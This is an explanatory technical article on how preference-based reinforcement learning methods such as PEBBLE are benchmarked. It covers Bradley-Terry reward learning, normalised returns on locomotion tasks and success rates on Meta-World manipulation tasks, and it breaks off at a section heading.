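# Benchmarks for learning reward functions from human preferences in reinforcement learning

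## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why testing it is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a rule that roughly captures the intention, but the agent will often satisfy the rule without doing what the programmer wanted.

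Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgments in place of a hand-written reward rule. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The survey treats "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name now familiar from chat systems, as the broader term because it also covers feedback other than comparisons. Researchers test preference-based methods mostly on simulated bodies, such as walking figures and robot arms.

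### The vocabulary, on a simulated walker

The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a collection of simulated physical tasks for comparing reinforcement learning methods. One of its simulated bodies is a walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. At every time step the simulator supplies a state, which for the walker is 24 numbers describing its body. The agent responds with an action, which is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. In practice it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts that network.

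An episode is one attempt from start to finish. In the Control Suite, it always lasts 1,000 steps, as *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the conditions rewarded in the walking task, which are a torso more than 1.2 metres off the ground, an upright posture and a forward speed of at least one metre per second. The running task raises the speed to eight. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1,000. A walker that spends 100 steps getting up and then walks perfectly has a return of about 900.

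Most algorithms also discount rewards during training, multiplying a reward *h* steps ahead by γ to the power *h*, where γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The score on the 0–1,000 scale is not discounted.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulator provides the reward at every step. A preference-based method does not receive this reward, so it trains a second neural network alongside the policy to estimate the reward from a state and an action.

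The agent first acts in the simulator under its current policy while the program records the states and actions. The program then takes segments of consecutive steps from this record. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses 50-step segments for the walker. Christiano and colleagues show human judges clips of one to two seconds.

Next the program chooses which pairs of segments to ask about. Each query takes a person's time, so most methods look for pairs whose answer would be informative instead of choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues train three reward networks on different resamples of the labels, draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, and keep the pairs on which the networks disagree most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

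The query then goes to a teacher, which is either a person or a simulated teacher, a program that answers from the task's own reward. The teacher can label the pair "first better", "second better" or "equal", and these labels are recorded as the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If a person cannot compare the two clips, the pair is discarded.

Now comes the step that turns choices into rewards. Nearly all methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\sigma^1, \sigma^2$ for the two segments. The model gives the probability that the teacher prefers the first:

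$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one segment. Suppose the reward network's outputs add up to 31 over the first segment and 29 over the second. The predicted probability that the teacher chooses the first segment is then exp(31)/(exp(31) + exp(29)) = 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the predicted chance that one beats the other.

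The network starts out with arbitrary rewards, and training corrects them by lowering the cross-entropy loss over the dataset $D$ of labelled pairs, where $\mu$ holds the two weights of the label:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \Big( \mu(1) \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

In the example, a label favouring the first segment adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss. A label favouring the second adds −log 0.12, or 2.13, and causes a large update that lowers the network's rewards for the first segment and raises them for the second. A label of "equal" moves the two segments' summed rewards closer together.

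The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, and the segments in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the result. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues regard its scale as arbitrary too, and rescale it to a standard mean and spread. Researchers therefore cannot check a learned reward just by subtracting it from the true reward. Each label also covers a whole segment and does not show which of the 50 steps deserved the credit, so the network can only work that out from many overlapping comparisons.

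People also sometimes press the wrong key, and they do so at about the same rate however obvious the answer is. The plain formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" label shrinks towards zero as the gap between the sums grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95.

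After the reward network is updated, the agent trains on its output as if it were an ordinary reward, and then the cycle repeats. In the walker experiments in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) with a limit of 1,400 queries, for example, the teacher answers 140 queries at a time, and the agent trains for 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, between batches.

Comparisons need to be collected repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their queries at the start, the results were poor because the agent soon reached situations unlike any that the labels covered. In the video game Pong, some agents learned from a reward that captured only part of the task. They avoided losing points but didn't learn to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

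Recent methods still use much of this recipe. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts people's running numerical ratings into comparisons, then fits its reward with the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss. *SENIOR* (2025) changes how the program selects pairs and how the agent explores, but keeps the batches of queries, the growing dataset of preferences and the store of past experience.

### Online and offline learning

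The loop above is online, meaning that the agent keeps collecting new experience while it learns, and the teacher judges the agent's recent behaviour. An offline method has only a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. It draws segments from the recordings, fits a reward to the labels and trains a policy from the same recordings. The policy does not run in the simulator until the final test.

Offline learning suits benchmarks because every research group can use the same data. The benchmark can even include human labels, since people need to give them only once. Kaufmann and colleagues point to two collections of this kind for control tasks, one from 2023 and one from 2024. However, if the trained policy reaches situations missing from the recordings, an offline method cannot make new queries to correct the reward there.

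Christiano and colleagues use "offline" for the variant of their method that makes all its queries at the start, although the agent in that experiment kept acting in the simulator throughout. An "off-policy" algorithm reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy, but it can still be online.

### Scoring against a hidden reward

Learning from preferences is hard to test because it is most useful for tasks that have no true reward to score the result against. Suppose a team has used a thousand comparisons to teach a robot to tidy a room. If the team had a formula that measured tidiness, it could have trained the robot on that formula and skipped the comparisons. Without one, the team can ask people to grade the result, but this is slow and hard to reproduce.

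Benchmark designers take a task that already has a programmed reward, hide that reward from the learner, and test whether the learner can recover good behaviour from comparisons alone. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: nobody has access to a human judge's reward function, and real people are too slow for testing many candidate methods. A simulated teacher uses the hidden reward to answer the learner's queries, the evaluators add it up to score the finished agent, and a separate agent trains on it directly to provide a reference level.

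This test is fair only if nothing other than the comparisons reveals the task. Atari games show the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with black, and they also covered the speedometer in a driving game. They removed episode endings that depend on behaviour, such as stopping when the robot falls, because these also reveal the task. They also deleted the penalty for large torques from the robots' true rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

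A benchmark that scores against a programmed reward inherits that reward's flaws, because the reward is only somebody's attempt to write down what they wanted. Lee and colleagues, in *PEBBLE*, found that a walker trained on the Control Suite's own reward learned to walk on one leg and achieved the maximum score. With 200 queries to a human, they got it to walk on both legs. The benchmark cannot credit that improvement, since the one-legged walker already has the maximum score.

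Such a benchmark is also limited to tasks for which someone has managed to write a reward, and these rewards tend to be simple. Christiano and colleagues note that the rewards in their robotics tasks are all quadratic functions of the measurements the agent receives, and that a simpler method of reward learning would have been enough for those tasks alone. Recovering such functions is therefore limited evidence that a method would work on tasks like tidying a room, where the reward is hard to write.

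### The scheme of Christiano and colleagues

Most later work follows the evaluation that Christiano and colleagues set up in 2017, which has a quantitative and a qualitative part.

A reward function *generates* a set of preferences if the teacher always prefers the segment with the higher total reward under that function. If a known function generates the preferences, an agent that learns from them should earn a high total reward under the same function. Quantitative evaluation compares this total with that of an agent trained directly on the function, and the aim is to come close to it.

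They applied this to eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant, an arm that reaches for a target, a pendulum and a double pendulum. These tasks come from OpenAI Gym, an older collection, so the walker is different from the one in the Control Suite. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the reference on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. One set of runs used labels from human contractors, and another used labels from an oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher true reward.

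Seven Atari games, in which the agent sees only screen images, were harder: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. With 3,300 oracle labels, the agents came close to the reference on BeamRider and Pong. They improved a great deal on Breakout and Space Invaders but never reached the reference.

The qualitative part deals with goals for which no reward exists. Christiano and colleagues stated each goal in words, labeled the comparisons themselves, and published videos of the results. The hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in under an hour. The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent learned to stay level with the other cars from 1,300 queries, though changes of scenery disrupted this behavior.

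These demonstrations are closer to the method's intended use than any score on the walker, but they are nearly useless for comparing two methods, because a video of a good backflip doesn't show how much better it is than another one. Human judges can compare methods, as in a Minecraft competition described by Kaufmann and colleagues, where people rank the entries by pairwise comparison. But people have to make new comparisons for every new entry, and the quantitative scheme became the norm.

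### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

New methods in this field usually report their scores next to those of two older ones.

PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer algorithm for training the policy. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for the robots, and Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method around PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn only from experience produced by the current policy and then discard it. This wastes data, but it works well with a reward that keeps changing, since no old rewards remain in the training data.

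PEBBLE mainly adds unsupervised pre-training and off-policy learning to the 2017 method, to get more out of each query. In pre-training, the agent explores without a task for 10,000 steps before the teacher answers any queries. Its reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the *k*-th nearest state in its memory, so it earns more for reaching unfamiliar states. An untrained walker only flails, and a teacher can convey little by choosing between two clips of flailing. After pre-training, the clips show more varied and coherent movement.

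PEBBLE then trains the policy with SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that keeps all past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Without correction, the buffer would fill up with rewards from outdated versions of the reward network, so PEBBLE relabels every stored step each time the network changes. On a task with a four-legged walker and 1,400 queries, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance significantly and that pre-training improved it further.

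Pre-training can be used with PPO as well as SAC, which complicates comparisons between papers. *PEBBLE* ran its standard PPO baseline without pre-training, and a variant with pre-training did better on two of the three locomotion tasks. *B-Pref* used pre-training and the same rule for choosing queries for both PEBBLE and the PPO baseline, which it called PrefPPO. The standard PPO baseline in *PEBBLE* is therefore weaker than PrefPPO in *B-Pref*.

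## Return on locomotion tasks

For walking and running tasks, the usual score of a method such as PEBBLE is the average true return of the policy it produces. The evaluator runs the finished policy for several episodes and averages the returns. Over $N$ episodes of $T$ steps this gives

$$\bar J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})$$

where $r$ is the true reward. The learned reward does not enter the formula. If the reward network has mistakenly learned to value hopping on the spot, the agent may collect a great deal of learned reward while its score stays low.

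The tasks share a 0–1,000 scale, but their reward functions $r$ are programmed differently, so a score of 500 can represent different levels of performance on different tasks.

### How the Control Suite computes a reward

The Control Suite builds its rewards with a helper function, `tolerance`. It returns 1 while a measurement such as torso height is inside a target range, and a smaller number, down to 0, the further the measurement moves outside it. Task designers multiply or average several of these terms, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Agents that have mastered a task usually still score a little below the maximum return of 1,000 because they start each episode at a standstill or in an awkward pose.

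Walker-walk turns its conditions on height, posture and speed into three terms. The height term $h$ is 1 when the torso is high enough. The posture term $u$ is 1 for an upright torso, 0.5 for a horizontal one and 0 for one that is upside down. The speed term $v$ rises in a straight line from 0 at standstill to 1 at the target speed, and stays at 1 above that. The reward for a step is

$$r = \frac{3h + u}{4} \times \frac{5v + 1}{6}$$

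A walker that stands still has $h = u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so it earns 1/6 per step, or 167 over an episode. A walker with the same posture moving at half the target speed earns 583. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a walker that slides along the ground at full speed with its torso horizontal earns only about 125. The walker-stand task leaves out the speed fraction, so a walker earns about 125 for lying flat.

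Cheetah-run has a simpler reward, with no posture term. The reward is the forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1. A cheetah that averages 7 metres per second has a return of about 700, and one that stands still has a return of 0.

The reward in Quadruped-walk is a posture term multiplied by a speed term. The speed term is 0.5 at a standstill and reaches 1 at half a metre per second forwards, so a quadruped that stands up and stays still gets a return of nearly 500. Quadruped-run raises the target speed to five metres per second but still gives a reward of 0.5 per step for standing.

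Two tasks with the same name can also have different rewards. MotrixLab's *2D Walker Robot*, a third-party version of the walker, sets the running speed to 5 instead of the Control Suite's 8 and ends the episode when the robot falls. Returns on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### Returns in Gym

The Gym tasks that Christiano and colleagues used have no upper limit of this kind. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, the reward for the two-legged Walker2d is a bonus for staying "healthy", plus a forward reward, minus a control cost of 0.001 times the sum of the squared actions. The robot is healthy when its torso height and angle are within set limits.

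With the default settings, the bonus is 1 per step and the forward reward equals the speed in metres per second. A robot that runs at 4 metres per second for 1,000 steps has a return of about 5,000, and one that runs at 5 has about 6,000. Because a faster robot always scores higher, the return alone doesn't show how close an agent is to the best possible score.

Returns from different Gym tasks are also hard to compare. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduce R4, a method that learns a reward from ratings of single clips ("bad", "neutral", "good") instead of comparisons. With simulated ratings, their agents had mean returns of 3,638 on HalfCheetah, 9,212 on a double pendulum and −19.9 on Reacher, an arm that moves to a target. Reacher's reward consists entirely of penalties, so even a perfect agent has a negative return.

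### Three normalised scores

Researchers express each return relative to a reference so that they can average or compare returns across tasks of different difficulty. They do this in at least three ways, which can give the same agent quite different scores.

Lee and colleagues, in *B-Pref*, divide by the return of an agent trained on the true reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}}$$

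Dividing an agent's return of 760 by a reference return of 950 gives a score of 0.8. The reference comes from a training run, so it changes with the algorithm and the length of training. A preference-based agent with a return of 600 scores 0.86 against a PPO agent that reached 700, and 0.63 against a SAC agent that reached 950. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues compared each method with its own reference. PEBBLE matched SAC with 1,400 queries, while their preference-based PPO baseline fell short of PPO even with up to 2,100. That comparison is fair to both methods as ways of learning a reward, but the raw returns are needed to show which agent walks better.

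Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, average the ratio over the whole of training:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t(\pi_{\hat r})}{r_t(\pi_{r})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps. The numerator is the true reward earned at step $t$ by the agent trained on the learned reward, and the denominator is the true reward earned at the same step by the agent trained on the true reward. A method that learns slowly scores lower, even if it catches up by the end of training.

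In their results for walker-walk with an oracle teacher, the average ratio was 0.54 during the first 190,000 steps, while labels were still coming in, and 0.91 over the remaining 310,000. The average over the whole of training was 0.77. *B-Pref* measures its ratio at convergence, so the comparable figure is around 0.91. Comparing 0.77 with a *B-Pref* score would badly underrate the method.

Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to the start of training, when both returns are small. Suppose the two agents' returns in four equal stretches of training are as follows:

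| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based agent | 100 | 400 | 800 | 900 |
| Reference agent | 50 | 500 | 900 | 950 |
| Ratio | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The ratio of the preference-based agent's return to the reference agent's averages 1.16, although the preference-based agent is behind for three quarters of the time. Dividing its total return by the reference agent's total gives 0.92. The two figures differ entirely because of the opening period, when neither agent can do the task.

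D4RL, a collection of datasets from 2020 for offline reinforcement learning, uses a scale that runs from random to expert:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

D4RL's normalized score is 0 for an agent that acts at random and 100 for a fully trained expert. D4RL publishes the returns of both agents for each task, so every research group can use the same reference values. Groups that report *B-Pref*'s ratio normally train their own reference agent. On HalfCheetah, the random agent's published return is −280 and the expert's is 12,135, so R4's return of 3,638 would score 32.

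### Adding a constant to the reward

*B-Pref* divides a method's return by that of a reference agent, and this ratio can change even when the agents' behavior doesn't. Suppose the method's agent has a return of 600 and the reference agent has 1,000, so the ratio is 0.6. Adding a bonus of 1 to the true reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode raises every agent's return by 1,000, whatever it does, so the task is the same. An oracle teacher gives the same labels, the reward network learns the same function from them, and the agent behaves identically, but the ratio rises to 1,600/2,000, or 0.8.

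Metcalf and colleagues average ratios, so their measure has the same weakness. D4RL's scale avoids it by subtracting a random agent's return from both returns before dividing. If a random agent has a return of 100, the method's agent scores (600 − 100)/(1,000 − 100), or 56 out of 100. The bonus adds 1,000 to every return, so the score becomes (1,600 − 1,100)/(2,000 − 1,100), which is still 56.

Multiplying the true reward by a positive number does not change any of these scores. The only problem is that they depend on the reward's zero point, which the designer of a task can set anywhere.

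On the quadruped tasks, standing still already earns a return of nearly 500, so the ratio of an agent's return to the reference return overstates its progress. An agent with a return of 750 against a reference of 950 has a ratio of 0.79, but it has closed only 56% of the gap between standing still and the reference.

Even on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, a robot can score well above 0 without walking. In Walker2d, the episode ends when the robot falls, and a random agent falls almost at once, with a return of about 2 in D4RL's reference values. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 in health bonuses. Since the expert's return is 4,592, standing still scores 22.

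When returns are negative, normalising them as a ratio can give the worse agent a higher score. In Kharyal and colleagues' experiments on Reacher, agents had a mean return of −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with RbRL, an older rating method. With the R4 agent as the reference, the RbRL agent would have a normalised return of about 2.

### Scores above 1

A reference agent trained on the true reward is only as good as its training, so another agent can outperform it, although Metcalf and colleagues describe theirs as an upper limit. If the reference agent had found the best possible policy, the ratio of another agent's average return to its own could not exceed 1. A ratio reliably above 1 therefore shows that training on the true reward fell short of the best policy.

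A learned reward can lead to a higher return than the true reward if it is easier to learn from. A true reward can describe the goal correctly but give an untrained agent little guidance. If the reward is zero until the robot stands, an agent on the ground receives the same reward for a useful push as for a useless twitch. A reward network fitted to comparisons may give some credit to the push, because pushes tend to appear in the segments that teachers prefer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that their robots did slightly better with 1,400 oracle labels than with the true reward, and suggested that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.

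A score can also exceed 1 when the reference agent skips PEBBLE's pre-training and so starts with less varied experience than PEBBLE. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues removed this advantage by giving the reference agents the same pre-training.

A normalised return above 1 can mean little early in training. Metcalf and colleagues trained a walker-run agent on a single round of crowdsourced labels and measured it after 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes. Its normalised return was 1.01, against 0.96 with oracle labels. The reference agent had trained no longer, so the 1.01 probably means that both ran equally poorly. After all ten rounds of labels, the average with oracle labels on the same task was 0.60, because by then the reference had learned to run faster than the agent trained on those labels.

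In the Control Suite, the highest possible ratio is 1,000 divided by the reference agent's return. The maximum is about 1.05 on a task where the reference agent reaches 950, and 2 where it reaches only 500. Ratios above 1 are therefore most likely, and least impressive, on tasks where the reference agent performs badly.

### High returns with the wrong gait

Walker-walk sets a minimum speed but no maximum, so a figure that runs at three metres per second with its torso upright gets the full reward. Metcalf and colleagues noticed this in their own results. In their pictures of the agent that people had taught to walk, one frame shows both feet off the ground, which means the agent is running. They could not tell from the pictures whether the agent that people had taught to run ever had both feet off the ground at once, and they note that the two behaviours may technically be swapped.

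In *PEBBLE*, a walker gets the maximum score while walking on one leg. Cheetah-run can produce similar results because its reward depends only on speed. A cheetah that slides forward on its back gets the same reward as one that gallops at the same speed.

Return can also be low for a gait that a person would prefer. A walker with a tidy two-legged gait at half a metre per second has a return of 583, far below that of the one-legged walker. If a person preferred the tidy gait and taught it successfully, the benchmark would record a failure. Both research groups found the odd gaits by watching the agents, which is a good reason to publish videos along with the scores.

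### Recent scores and the room for improvement

Kharyal and colleagues recently compared R4 on six Control Suite tasks with RbRL and three preference-based methods: PEBBLE, SURF (2022) and QPA (2024). All five methods had the same number of labels from a simulated teacher, but a label for R4 or RbRL rates one clip, while a label for the others compares two. The table gives the mean return over the last 100 episodes, with five runs per method. The "standing still" column is derived from the reward formulas, not taken from their results.

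| Task | Standing still | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-stand | 1,000 | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Walker-walk | 167 | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Cheetah-run | 0 | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 500 | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 1,000 | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

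None of these returns is close to 1,000. The highest is R4's 748 on cheetah-run, which corresponds to an average speed of about 7.5 metres per second. PEBBLE's 154 on walker-stand is only slightly higher than the return for a walker lying on the floor.

The standing-still column changes how the quadruped results should be interpreted. No method averages more than 500 on quadruped-run. RbRL's average of 467 has a standard deviation of only 27, as one would expect if its agents rolled onto their feet and then stayed put. A tilted robot that moves slowly could get the same return, so the average does not prove that the agents stood still, but it is not evidence that they ran either. R4's average of 501 on quadruped-walk is harder to interpret because its standard deviation is 198, so some agents probably walked and others did not get up.

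On walker-walk, R4's lead over QPA was statistically significant in final return but not in area under the learning curve, which sums returns over the whole of training.

These tasks are closer to being solved than they appear from the table. PEBBLE's return on walker-walk there is 246, but in 2021 the same method matched SAC on walker-walk, cheetah-run and quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries. Kharyal and colleagues collected 10 labels at a time on most tasks, whereas the earlier experiments on the walker collected 140. With plentiful correct labels, the easier tasks leave little room for improvement. Metcalf and colleagues gave their agents 1,000 oracle labels, and after the last label the average normalised return was 0.96 for standing, 0.91 for walking and 0.60 for running.

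Some recent work, such as *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), leaves locomotion out of its main comparison. *UBP2* tests a method that plans ahead with a learned model of the simulator, and its main results cover ten robot-arm tasks. On the walker's standing and walking tasks, a thousand oracle labels leave less than a tenth of the scale for a new method to show an improvement. There is more room on the running task or with a much smaller feedback budget.

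## Success rate on manipulation tasks

Researchers usually score robot-arm manipulation tasks by success rate, the share of evaluation episodes in which the arm meets the task's goal condition. An agent that presses a button in 8 of 10 episodes has a success rate of 0.8. The arm has only one thing to achieve in such a task, whereas a walker earns reward for every step it spends walking, which makes return a natural score for it.

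Most preference-based papers take their robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) describes the interface all the tasks share. An action is four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper's fingers. An observation is 39 numbers, which cover the hand, the fingers, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the position of the goal. Meta-World's designers built it to train one agent on many tasks, but preference-based researchers normally train a separate agent for each.

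### The success condition

After every step the simulator sets a success flag, which is 1 if the arm has accomplished the task and 0 otherwise. The flag usually depends on a distance threshold set separately in each task's code. The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* guide says to judge agents by their success rate over a set of tasks and goal positions, and to ignore the reward they collected in training.

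In button-press, the arm has to push in a button on the front of a box. The flag is 1 when the button is within 2 centimetres of its target position, measured along the direction of the push. In sweep-into, the arm has to sweep a puck across a table into a hole. The flag is 1 when the puck is within 5 centimetres of the target point in the hole, measured horizontally.

A success rate is easier to interpret than a normalised return because it needs no reference agent and doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. The two scores should not be mixed. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues report normalised returns for the walker and the quadruped but success rates for button-press and sweep-into, so a score of 0.8 means 80% of the reference agent's return on the first two tasks and success in 80% of episodes on the others.

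A success rate also discards a lot of information. A puck that stops 6 centimetres from the target counts the same as one the arm never touched. An arm that knocks the puck into the hole by accident gets the same credit as one that sweeps it in carefully.

### Dense labels and yes-or-no scores

The simulated teacher compares segments by the task's dense reward, which rises gradually as the arm makes progress, not by the success flag used to evaluate the agent.

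In the current rewards, which McLean and colleagues call V2, the designers write a task as several conditions and give each a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the arm fully satisfies it. They combine two conditions that must both hold with the Hamacher product:

$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If either value is close to 0, so is the result, and if one of them is 1, the result equals the other. For sweep-into, let $g$ measure how well the fingers enclose the puck and $p$ how close the puck is to the hole. The reward per step is

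$$r = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the puck is within 5 cm of the target} \\ 2g + 6H(g,p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An arm that grips the puck firmly ($g = 1$) and holds it just outside the hole ($p = 0.9$) earns 7.4 per step. If it does this for 400 steps of a 500-step episode, it collects at least 2,960 but fails the task. A second arm that fumbles for 400 steps at 1 per step, then sweeps the puck in and earns 10 per step for the last 100, collects only 1,400 but succeeds. Ranking the two arms by return therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by success.

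The agent can learn to hover instead of finishing the task even when every label is correct. *B-Pref* uses 25-step segments on these tasks, so the total reward is 185 for a segment of hovering, 25 for one of fumbling, and 250 for one with the puck in the hole. An oracle teacher ranks all three correctly. But if the agent has never put the puck in the hole, no query can include a segment where it does, and the reward network has no evidence that finishing is better than hovering. The network might agree with the teacher on nearly every pair of segments the agent produces while the success rate stays at zero.

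An agent can also succeed with a learned reward that often disagrees with the teacher. Suppose the network learns only that the puck should be near the hole and ignores the fingers. It will disagree with the teacher about many pairs in which the puck hasn't moved yet, because the true reward then depends on the grip. An agent that maximises this crude reward may still push the puck in every time.

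Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward on sweep-into, using episodes from an agent trained with PEBBLE, and found them reasonably well aligned apart from their scale. Even when the two rewards match closely, the agent can fail if they differ in the last few centimetres, so this comparison can usefully supplement the success rate but not replace it.

If the simulated teacher used the success flag to compare segments, the agent would be trained and evaluated by the same standard, but the labels would carry little information. Early in training neither segment in a pair contains a success, so the teacher would label nearly every pair "equal". Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards because sparse ones, which are zero until the task is done, add a separate problem of exploration. However, a teacher that uses dense rewards also passes on the reward designer's knowledge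 of how to do the task, such as the need to grasp the puck first. A person might give similar guidance, but only if they also favour partial progress.

An agent that maximises the true dense reward may still fail at the task. Meta-World's original rewards, V1, worked reasonably well for some tasks, but McLean and colleagues report that on others, optimising them would never produce a policy with a high success rate. A preference-based method that recovered such a reward perfectly would still score badly. The V2 designers therefore aimed for rewards that would let PPO succeed reliably on every task after 20 million training steps. PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. On the rest, a preference-based method's low score may be due to the reward or the training algorithm rather than the preferences, so papers also need to report the success rate of an agent trained on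 the true reward.

### Success at any moment or at the end

The flag can change during an episode, and an evaluator has to turn its 0s and 1s into a single verdict. One rule counts the episode as a success if the flag was 1 at any step. A stricter rule looks only at the last step. With $f_t$ for the flag at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step, the two verdicts are

$$s_{\text{any}} = \max_{t} f_t \qquad\qquad s_{\text{end}} = f_T$$

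Suppose an arm has to push a puck to a mark 20 centimetres away on an open table, with a threshold of 5 centimetres. The arm pushes at one centimetre per step and doesn't stop. The flag changes to 1 at step 15, when the puck is 5 centimetres short of the mark, and returns to 0 after step 25, when the puck is 5 centimetres past it. By the end of the episode the puck is on the floor. The first rule counts this as a success and the second as a failure.

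An episode can count as successful if the agent meets the goal at any step, or only if the goal is met at the last step. If an agent stops a puck on the target in four episodes out of ten, pushes it through the target in another four and misses in two, its success rate is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second. The first rate can never be lower than the second. The evaluation code released with *B-Pref* uses the first rule, taking the highest value of the success flag over the episode.

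The choice hardly matters on some tasks, because a puck that has dropped into a hole usually stays there and a drawer that the arm has pushed shut usually stays shut. It matters more when the arm has to hold an object in place, or when nothing stops the object from sliding on.

If an episode counts as a success whenever the condition is met at any step, an agent can also succeed by luck. A flailing arm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of first meeting the condition at each step will meet it in about 39% of 500-step episodes. If only the final step counts, an agent that completes the task can still fail, because it keeps acting and may knock the object away again if the learned reward is inaccurate at that stage. Whether this should count as a failure depends on the use. A robot that a person switches off after the job only needs to meet the condition once, while one that runs unattended needs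 to still meet it at the end.

### The sampling error of a success rate

Each evaluation episode gives only a yes or a no, so a success rate from a few episodes is imprecise. If the agent's true success rate is $p$ and the evaluator runs $n$ independent episodes, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true success rate of 0.8 and 10 episodes, the standard error of the measured success rate is $\sqrt{0.16/10}$, or about 0.13. The same agent succeeds in all 10 episodes about one time in nine, and in 6 or fewer about one time in eight. The standard error falls to 0.057 with 50 episodes and to 0.04 with 100.

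Comparing two methods takes more episodes than evaluating one, because both scores are uncertain. If one agent's true success rate is 0.8 and the other's is 0.9, the evaluator needs about 100 episodes per agent for the 0.1 difference to be twice its standard error. With 10 episodes each, the difference is smaller than its standard error, and the worse agent will often score higher.

It is easy to read too much into a perfect score. An agent with a true success rate of only 0.74 will succeed in ten episodes out of ten about one time in twenty. The standard error formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it gives zero when the observed rate is 1.

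The error also grows if researchers report the best point on a learning curve. An agent whose true success rate stays at 0.8 through 20 evaluations of 10 episodes each has about a 90% chance of scoring perfectly at least once. Reporting the final score, or an average over the last several evaluations, avoids this.

McLean and colleagues evaluated their multi-task agents on 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position. Running more episodes reduces the chance variation in testing one trained agent, but not the variation between training runs, since separate runs of the same method can produce agents with quite different true success rates.

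### Versions of Meta-World

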